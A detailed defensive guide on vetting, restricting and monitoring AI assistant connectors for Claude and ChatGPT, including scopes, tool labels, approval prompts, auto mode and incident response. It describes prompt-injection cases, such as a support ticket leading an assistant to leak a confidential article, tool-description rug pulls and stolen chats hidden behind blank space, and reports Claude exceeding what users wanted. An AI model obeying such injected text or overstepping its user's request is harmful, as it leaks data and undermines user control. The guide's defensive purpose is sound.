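### Refusing or narrowing a permission

Anthropic advises users to limit scopes where they can and to deny access if a request seems unnecessary. How much they can limit depends on the service's sign-in screen.

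Google's *How to handle granular permissions* explains that if a connector requests both Gmail and Calendar, the user can approve Calendar alone. If it requests only one permission, the user has to accept or refuse it as a whole. A user therefore can't allow reading but refuse deletion when a connector requests full Gmail access as a single permission.

When a user refuses a permission, Google expects developers to turn off the features that depend on it. A user can start with the fewest permissions the task seems to need, and reconnect with more if something useful doesn't work.

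On Microsoft's sign-in screen, the developer supplies the app's name and logo, and Microsoft doesn't validate who owns them. The permission descriptions are more reliable because they come from the service that holds the data, so a dishonest developer can't reword them. A blue "verified" badge means the publisher has verified its identity with Microsoft. Clicking the publisher's name may also show its domain and the date the app was created.

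If an employee isn't allowed to grant a permission, Microsoft blocks the request and tells the employee to ask an administrator. Some administrators see an extra checkbox, and ticking it grants the access for the whole organisation. It is off by default, and an administrator who is only trying out a connector should leave it off.

### Why a shared key gives everyone the same access

Some connectors use an API key, a kind of password for software, instead of individual sign-ins. Claude stores the key and sends it with every request, whoever is asking, so the service can't apply each person's own permissions. If a finance director creates a key that can read the payroll, an intern who uses the connector can ask Claude for everyone's salary.

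Anthropic recommends shared keys for services, such as internal tools, where everyone in the organisation uses one credential, and individual sign-in where people need their own accounts. An owner who uses a shared key should create one that gives access only to what every member is allowed to see.

In Claude, the "No sign-in" option can mean either that the server is open to anyone with its address or that everyone shares a key. To add a key, an owner chooses "No sign-in" and enters the key under "Request headers", a beta feature that only some organisations have. A member who reaches private records without ever signing in should ask the owner which credential the connector uses.

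### Sorting the tools

The next step is to go through the tool list and decide what each tool could change. OpenAI gives developers definitions that also work for users:

| Group | Examples | Sensible starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Retrieving records, calculating, previewing a change | Allow if the task needs it |
| Write | Posting a message, uploading a file, starting a job | Require approval |
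| Destructive | Deleting, overwriting, cancelling, removing someone's access, making an irreversible transaction | Block unless the task needs it |

Under OpenAI's definitions, a tool can count as destructive even if the user can undo its action. A tool that sends messages can also count as destructive if nobody can take them back.

A tool's read-only and destructive labels are the builder's own claims, and many builders don't provide any. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers and found no labels on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. Each server had labels on either all of its tools or none. Missing labels are too common to be a sign of hostility, but without them the user has to work out from names and descriptions which tools are read-only and which are destructive.

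In a July 2026 census of 98,291 tools on remote servers, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found that only 3.1% had a label from their builders declaring a destructive operation. This figure doesn't measure how many tools can destroy something, because the researchers read the labels without running the tools.

Descriptions can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code and found at least one mismatch on 775 of 2,214 servers (35%). The mismatches were concentrated in a fairly small group of servers. Many may come from carelessness, but a careless description of a deletion tool is as dangerous to a user as a dishonest one.

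An approval screen may not show all the text the model receives, so a clean-looking description is not proof that a connector is safe.

In Claude, a user can open the connector's page and set any unneeded tool to "Blocked". Some services offer the stronger option of limiting tools on their own server. For example, an owner who adds GitHub's connector to Claude can choose settings that make GitHub's server offer only its read-only tools. This limit applies to everyone who uses that connector, whatever their own settings in Claude.

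### Comparing the input fields with the task

A read-only tool can still collect too much data. OpenAI gives the example of a connector for booking employees' flights. One of its tools looks up flight schedules, but its input fields include summaryOfConversation, userAnnualIncome and userHomeAddress.

To look up a schedule, an airline needs the airports and the date. It might use a home address to suggest the nearest airport, but a city would be enough for that. It doesn't need the user's income. The conversation summary is the most worrying field because it could include whatever the user has been discussing, such as a medical problem or a plan to resign. Because the tool only reads data, the assistant may fill in all three fields and send them without asking the user.

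Even an honest developer may ask for more information than the connector needs. OpenAI's rules for listed plugins forbid fields that collect broad context "just in case", but allow a short field about what the user wants if it clearly improves the result. Nobody enforces these rules on custom connectors, but a user can still check one against them.

A simple test is whether the service would ask for the same information if the user did the task on its website. Open-ended fields such as "notes", "context" or "reason" need the most care, because the model can put almost anything in them. If the app doesn't show the fields, the builder's documentation may list them.

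### Dangerous combinations

The three ingredients of the "lethal trifecta" (private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out) can come from different connectors. Model Context Protocol notes that the risk of an email search tool depends on the other tools in the session.

PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* describes a company that connects an AI assistant to Confluence, where it keeps internal documents, and Zendesk, where it answers customers. A customer submits a support ticket containing hidden instructions. The assistant reads the ticket, finds a confidential article in Confluence and posts it as a reply to the customer. The attack works even though the Confluence connector only reads and the Zendesk connector does what a support tool should do.

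PromptArmor also lists what common connectors contribute:

| Connector | Private data | Text from strangers | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Contracts, financial details, credentials | Any incoming message | Sending and forwarding |
| Calendar | Attendees, agendas, attached documents | Invitations from outside | Creating events, answering invitations |
| Team chat | Internal channels, direct messages | Channels shared with other companies | Posting messages |
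| Shared files | Internal documents, departmental data | Files from outside guests | Creating sharing links, inviting people |
| Customer records | Contact details, contract terms | Web forms, survey answers | Creating and updating records |

An email connector with sending switched on has all three ingredients on its own. The assistant's built-in features also count toward the three. Web search brings in text from strangers and can send data out, because a website's owner can record the addresses the assistant requests.

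Users have to spot a dangerous combination themselves. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol reported that new labels to help apps recognise one were still only proposals from developers.

Removing one ingredient is usually enough. The company in PromptArmor's example could block the tool that posts replies and have its staff read the assistant's drafts before pasting them in. It would also need to turn off web search, because the article could leak through a search. If the connector itself is hostile, the user can remove only the private data, because the connector supplies the other two ingredients.

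### Where the data goes next

The company that runs the server may pass the data to others, including another AI company. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed the 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and judged that 189 (39%) may call another AI service. It counted connectors that appeared likely to do this, without confirming each case. PromptArmor sells security monitoring for this kind of risk.

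The practice is less widespread when measured by tool, as PromptArmor flagged 386 of 7,517 tools, about 5%. The most common kinds generated text or images, searched by meaning, or summarised documents. Five of the 20 tools from the file-storage company Box used AI. A user who wants Claude to fetch files from Box without a second AI service reading them may be able to block those five tools and keep the rest.

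Most of these connectors offer AI features that their companies already had. But the second service may store the data in another country, keep it longer or train its models on it. PromptArmor says a search of Zoom meetings could send the user's query to any of twelve outside AI providers.

A connector's privacy policy is where to check who receives the data. OpenAI requires a listed plugin's policy to name the categories of recipients, and many companies also publish a list of subprocessors, the outside firms that handle data for them. A company with strict rules about where its data is processed needs to read both the policy and the list. Anthropic warns that its setting for keeping Claude's own processing in the United States doesn't change where connected services process data.

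### What a workspace owner decides

In a workspace, an owner makes many of these choices for other people. According to Anthropic, the owner decides whether the organisation has a connector and which groups can use it, and the member normally decides whether to connect an account.

Anthropic suggests that most organisations start with read-only access. A group can get write access later, once it has shown that its work requires it and the person responsible for data risk has agreed. At a fictional company in Anthropic's example, everyone can read the shared drive and the wiki, but only engineers can write to the ticket tracker, because they file tickets all day. Engineers who work on payments can't write to it, because their data is more sensitive.

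In Claude, an owner can set a tool, or a whole group of tools, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for everyone. Members can't loosen these settings. Claude sorts the tools into groups such as read-only and write/delete. This sorting may rely on the builder's labels, so an owner should look through the read-only group before allowing all of it.

ChatGPT has similar controls for many apps. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, an administrator can turn read and write actions on or off, and can choose whether to enable all actions the builder adds later, only the read actions, or none. For a custom connector, disabling new actions is safest, because somebody then has to review each one. Some apps lack these controls, so the administrator can only allow or refuse the whole app.

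The permissions a connector requests from the outside service need a separate check. For ChatGPT's Outlook and Teams apps, some permissions need approval from the company's Microsoft administrator, who can only accept or cancel the request as a whole. To leave out a permission, the ChatGPT administrator must first turn off every action that requires it.

Owners can also authorise some connectors once for everybody through the company's login system. Unlike with a shared key, members keep their individual permissions. But they skip the sign-in step, so the owner has to check the scopes for them.

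### A worked example: an expense-report connector

Suppose the office manager of a twelve-person design studio wants Claude to find last month's expenses that lack receipts and draft a report. The studio uses Larkfield, a fictional expense service with its own custom connector. The manager has found the connector's address on Larkfield's website and confirmed that Larkfield built and runs the server.

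The sign-in screen has a box for each permission:

| Permission | Does the task need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| View expenses and receipts | Yes | Accept |
| Create and edit reports | Yes, for the draft | Accept |
| Approve reimbursements | No | Refuse |
| Search Gmail for missing receipts | No, staff upload their own | Refuse |

The Gmail search could save time, but it would give Larkfield access to the manager's email to find a few receipts. The manager can ask colleagues for them instead.

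After connecting, but before using the connector, the manager reads the tool list:

| Tool | Builder's label | Input fields | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_expenses | Read-only | Start date, end date, employee | Allow |
| get_receipt | Read-only | Expense number | Allow |
| create_draft_report | Write | Month, expense numbers | Require approval |
| suggest_category | Read-only | Merchant, amount, conversation summary | Block |
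| email_report | Read-only | Report number, recipient, message | Block |
| delete_expense | Destructive | Expense number | Block |
| approve_reimbursement | Destructive | Report number | Block |

The suggest_category tool doesn't need the conversation summary, since the merchant and the amount are enough to tell a train ticket from a hotel room. The label on email_report is wrong, because sending a report is a write action. Larkfield may have made an honest mistake, but an app that relied on the label could send the report without the user's approval. The manager blocks both tools and reports the problems to Larkfield.

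Next, the manager considers the connector's data and tools together. The expenses are private, and the receipts contain text from strangers, so a supplier could hide instructions in an invoice. Blocking email_report removes one way to send data out. The manager also turns off web search and the studio's email connector for this job. The draft report stays in Larkfield, where only the manager can see it.

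Larkfield's privacy policy names an outside AI company that reads uploaded receipts. That company already receives receipts when staff upload them, so the three tools the manager hasn't blocked don't add a new recipient.

The manager decides to connect with limits. If other staff will use the connector, the workspace owner should block the same four tools for everyone and require individual sign-in, so that each designer can see only their own claims, as in Larkfield.

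Other facts would have led to a different answer:

| If this were the case | Decision |
|---|---|
| The manager only wanted to ask questions, and Larkfield offered read-only access with no unnecessary fields | Connect, with web search and email still off |
| The conversation summary were a field in search_expenses | Decline until Larkfield removes it, because the task needs that tool and Claude's settings block whole tools |
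| One permission covered everything, including approving payments | Decline, or use a Larkfield account that can't approve payments |
| Larkfield offered only a shared key that could read everyone's claims | Don't offer it to the staff |
| An unknown company ran the server | Decline, and upload an exported list of expenses instead |

Real expense services show that narrower access is practical. Ramp lets users choose between full and read-only access when they sign in, and its connections expire after 30 days. With the Expensify connector, Claude can search expenses and identify missing receipts, but Expensify says it can't edit expenses, approve reports or reimburse anyone. That would cover the first half of the manager's task. However, Claude can also analyse trips and chats, so even a read-only connector may give access to more data than the task requires.

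## Using, monitoring and removing a connector

The office manager in the expense example checked Larkfield's tools once, but Larkfield could add a tool or rewrite a description the next day. Anthropic told developers in July 2026 that Claude picks up a server's new tools on the next connection, so the manager could use a version nobody at the studio has checked.

Security researchers call it a rug pull when a builder waits until people trust a harmless connector and then makes it malicious. Invariant Labs demonstrated one with its trivia tool, whose description changed only after the user had approved the tool.

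The connector's page in the user's settings, which shows the permission for each tool, is a better guide to such changes than the directory listing. The listing can be out of date because Anthropic requires a separate, reviewed edit to change the tool names on it.

### How often connectors change

The most detailed record of these changes is PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, which covers the connectors live on both assistants from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 (37%) changed in some way:

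| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed their input fields | 664 |
| Connectors that began sending the model general instructions | 283 |
| New permission scopes | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the server addresses they use | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained write tools | 21 |

Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10. By the end, four tools were labeled destructive, up from none. The connector also began sending general instructions, as many others did once ChatGPT introduced a field for them.

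Most of this looks like ordinary development. Slack's connector gained tools for creating channels and editing messages, and the connector for Miro, an online whiteboard, gained tools for creating boards and diagrams. PromptArmor doesn't identify any of the changes as an attack. But anyone who had chosen one of the 21 read-only connectors because it couldn't alter anything could no longer rely on that.

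The "9 minutes" in the title counts every change, and a few busy connectors account for many of them. Datadog's alone had 310.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry. Of these, 40.6% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's address had moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of those moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an app can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The risk is lower for Claude users who typed in a server's address themselves, because Claude keeps connecting to that address.

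Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for openly worded tool poisoning and found none. The scanner couldn't detect disguised instructions, and a remote server may run different code from the code its builder publishes. Still, the result makes it more likely that most of the silent changes were innocent.

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) reconstructed 120 snapshots of the registry to measure how quickly its entries change. The snapshots cover 19,099 servers over 89 days from the end of April 2026. Among servers with enough snapshots to compare, 75.2% of entries never changed, while the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. On average, 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days.

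Bharti's 3.3% is based on the registry's own description of each server, a blurb of at most 100 characters. A builder can rewrite every tool description on the server without changing that blurb, so the figure doesn't measure how often the text that reaches the model changes. PromptArmor's figures are closer to what a Claude or ChatGPT user faces, although they cover only directory connectors, not custom ones.

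Bharti's results are more useful for deciding which connectors to check. PromptArmor suggests using a connector's past changes to predict future ones. Bharti tested a similar approach by ranking servers on their earlier description changes and rechecking the top 5%. This caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed later, because few servers had any earlier changes. New servers changed several times as often in their first week as they did ten weeks later. Someone with five connectors can check them all, and check the newest ones more often.

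### Telling a suspicious change from an ordinary one

The number of changes is weak evidence of a builder's intentions. It is more useful to check whether a change fits the connector's purpose and whether it gives the builder something the task doesn't need.

| What changed | Probably ordinary | Reason to stop and ask |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A file-storage connector can now share files | An expense connector can now search email |
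| Description | It explains more clearly when to use the tool | It covers other companies' tools, or tells the model to hide something from the user |
| Input fields | A search accepts a date range | A search requires a summary of the conversation |
| Permissions | A new scope matches a feature the service has announced | The connector wants full access for a task that only involves reading |
| Address | The service announces the move on its website | An email asks users to reconnect at an unfamiliar domain |

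PromptArmor found that a connector called Aleph had begun instructing the model to call a feedback tool whenever a result was wrong, incomplete or awkward to get. The builder presumably wanted to improve the product, but the feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work. Users who object to sharing this data can block the feedback tool.

Comparing versions of a connector requires a record of the old one. For most people, a screenshot of the tool list and permissions, taken on the day of connecting, is enough. Because new servers change often, it would be reasonable to check after a week and then monthly. If the app doesn't show full descriptions, the builder's release notes may mention the changes.

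Narrow permissions also limit what a rug pull can do, since a new deletion tool won't work if the user granted only read access. To get more access, the connector normally has to send the user through sign-in again. An unexpected sign-in screen therefore deserves as much attention as the first one.

Some of Anthropic's products require approval before they use a new tool. On Anthropic's developer platform, connector tools need approval by default so that newly added ones don't run without it. According to Anthropic's *Custom connectors*, a guide to Claude Science, every tool from a custom connector starts at "Ask each time". Neither default would have stopped Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack, in which a tool's rewritten description made the assistant misuse a different tool.

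### Reading a tool approval

A tool approval is the user's last chance to see a request before the server receives it. The user should check which connector will act, who or what will receive the result, and what information is in the fields. They should open the full details and scroll to the end of every long value, because a demonstration attack by Invariant Labs hid stolen chats behind blank space.

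Each item in Claude's request to a tool should follow from what the user asked for. When the office manager asks Claude for a draft report on October's expenses, the request to the tool should contain the month and some expense numbers. If it also contains a notes field that wasn't there before, Larkfield has changed the tool, and the manager should deny the request and look at the tool list again.

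Anthropic advises clicking "Always allow" only for a server and tool that the user trusts "to run unsupervised". The setting suits a read-only tool with narrow inputs, such as one that looks up an expense by its number. It is a poor choice for a tool that sends messages, shares files or moves money, and for any tool with an open-ended text field. The permission may also stay in effect after the tool changes from the version the user approved.

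### Whether people read approval prompts

Users accept most approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its coding assistant, accepted 93% of them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. That doesn't prove users are careless, since most requests are harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back when the question seems worth their time.

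Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the organisers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no files of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. They were also judging computer commands, which are harder to understand than a connector prompt that shows an email and its recipient, so people may catch more problems in connector prompts. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it wants Claude to work longer without interruption.

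theaimarketingcollective (2026), in *Claude Code stops asking about most commands on Friday*, describes a less gloomy result from a browser game by ScaleX. Players made 409,000 decisions about an AI agent's commands and missed about one threat in three. They knew they were looking for threats, which probably explains much of the difference. They also made mistakes in the other direction, blocking one harmless clean-up command 45% of the time.

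Both results suggest that approval prompts work best when there are few of them. A user can choose "Always allow" for narrow read-only tools and block tools the task doesn't need. The remaining prompts will mostly concern actions that deserve a careful look.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to an automated check. It made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In October, it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. Users can still approve each action themselves or skip approvals altogether.

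The check has two parts. One scans material that Claude fetches, such as web pages and tool results, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control. The other reviews an action before it runs. This second part receives the user's messages and Claude's tool requests but not the tool results or Claude's explanations, so hostile text in a result can't influence it directly.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, which Willison points out still leaves 11%. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

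Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% in the same test with approvals and auto mode switched off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

These results don't show how well auto mode handles a hostile connector. They come from Claude Code, and Anthropic's account of the scan covers fetched material but not tool descriptions, where a connector's builder could most easily hide instructions. The second part of the check might still block an action caused by those instructions, but it could be less likely to do so when the data is going to a server that the user chose to connect.

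Auto mode also changes what a connector's tool settings do. *2.2 Modes and Governance* (2026), a training page for the company Grupo Salinas, sets out how the settings and modes combine:

| Tool setting | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Read-only tools run, and Claude decides about the rest | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Claude decides | Runs |
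| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

"Needs approval" therefore guarantees a prompt only in Manual mode. "Blocked" works in all three modes, so it is the right setting for a tool the user never wants Claude to use. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers Claude's browser extension, recommends watching Claude closely or returning to Manual mode for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name.

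A workspace owner can require approval across the organisation for connector tools that write data, whatever individual members have chosen. According to Anthropic, this requirement applies in Claude Code even in the mode that bypasses other approval prompts.

### Switching connectors off, and the Research feature

In Claude, the "+" button in a chat opens a list where the user can turn each connector on or off for that conversation. Anthropic advises turning off any that aren't in use. Doing this before the first message is best, because it should keep the connector's descriptions out of the conversation.

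The switches matter most for Research, a feature that lets Claude search up to hundreds of sources to investigate a question. While doing so, Claude can use connector tools without further approval. Anthropic tells users to disable write tools before using Research and reminds them that Claude may send a connector many requests.

Disabling write tools doesn't stop leaks through search queries, which is how ChatGPT's research mode leaked Linear tickets in the test described earlier. It is safer to research public sources with private connectors turned off, then start a new conversation for the company's own files with both the custom connector and web search turned off.

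Research can't use tools from local servers, so a desktop extension is not exposed in this way.

### What Lockdown Mode restricts and costs

ChatGPT has a stricter setting, called Lockdown Mode, for people who handle sensitive data. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it limits the outgoing requests that an attacker could use to steal data. Where it is available, users of personal accounts and self-serve Business accounts can turn it on in Settings, under Security.

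| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show web images, but image generation still works |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, but users can still upload their own |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | No network access |
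| Connected apps on personal and self-serve Business accounts | No live access or write actions that conflict with the protections |

For someone with a personal account, the last row probably removes most of the reason to add a custom connector. Lockdown Mode makes more sense for someone who wants to discuss confidential material in ChatGPT and can do without live connections. They can turn it off for a single chat, but should then keep confidential material out of that chat.

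In a company workspace, administrators choose which apps and actions are available to users in Lockdown Mode, which doesn't automatically turn off every app. OpenAI recommends against any action in an untrusted app, and against write actions in a trusted app if an outsider might see the result. This advice would rule out replying on a public support ticket, even if the company trusts the support software.

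Lockdown Mode also doesn't keep hostile instructions out of the conversation. An uploaded file can still contain them and cause a wrong answer. OpenAI says some risk of data theft remains, particularly through the apps that stay enabled. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex.

### Signs of trouble

Attacks often leave the answer looking normal, so the clues tend to be in the approval prompts, the tool details and the connected accounts. These deserve attention:

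- The assistant wants to use a connector that has nothing to do with the task.
- A request contains personal details, file contents or a long stretch of blank space.
- A message is going to an address or phone number the user doesn't recognise.
- An error message asks for a password, a key or a private file before the tool will work.
- The assistant mentions a suspicious instruction, even if it then carries on.
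- The answer includes an unexpected link, especially one that contains an account number.
- The connector asks the user to sign in again and requests more access.
- The user's account shows sent messages, shared files or changed settings that nobody asked for.

Most of these can have an innocent cause. A service may ask people to sign in again because their session has expired, and an assistant may pick the wrong connector by mistake. It takes little effort to deny the request and check. If private data has gone somewhere unexpected, or the account shows actions the user can't explain, the user should treat it as an attack.

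### What to do after a suspected attack

1. Stop the chat. Use the stop button and don't ask the assistant to investigate in the same conversation, because the hostile text is still there. Keep the conversation and take screenshots of the tool requests, which may be the only record of what left.

2. Disconnect the connector. On Claude's individual plans, open the connector's three-dot menu and choose Remove. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to delete it in the organisation's settings, which removes it for everyone. A member should disconnect their own account and tell the owner at once.

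3. Revoke access at the service itself. Open the security settings of the connected account, such as Google or Slack, find the connector or its operator in the list of connected apps, and remove it. Disconnecting in Claude may not end an intermediary's own access to the account.

4. Change exposed credentials. Replace every password, key or login code that appeared in the conversation or in files the assistant opened. Start with the email account, because an attacker can use it to reset other passwords. If the connector used a shared key, cancel that key at the service and create a new one.

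5. Check the service's activity log. Look for messages sent, files downloaded or shared, new forwarding rules and new connected apps, going back to the day the connector was added.

6. Report the server. Give its exact address, the date and the screenshots, but cover any passwords or private data.

Local servers need extra care at the second and fourth steps. Removing a desktop extension doesn't undo anything its code has already done to the computer. The user should take it offline, change passwords from a different device and ask someone with security experience to examine the computer.

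The activity log can be hard to interpret. In its documentation on using personal connectors in shared channels, Anthropic says Claude records its actions under the user's name, so an attacker's action may look like the user's own. Comparing the times in the log with the conversation can help to tell them apart. A log also can't show what the server's operator did with data the server was allowed to read. On ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, administrators may also be able to review app activity in OpenAI's compliance records.

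Users can report a malicious MCP server through Anthropic's Bug Bounty Program, according to the company's current documentation. Its help page on custom connectors instead lists the vulnerability disclosure programme, where users select the Model Context Protocol's GitHub address as the "Asset". Either route should reach Anthropic. ChatGPT users can contact OpenAI through its help centre.

The service whose name or data the connector used may be able to warn other customers, so it is worth telling too. If the leak involved customer or patient information, the company may have a legal duty to report it within days, so whoever handles privacy should know before the technical investigation ends.
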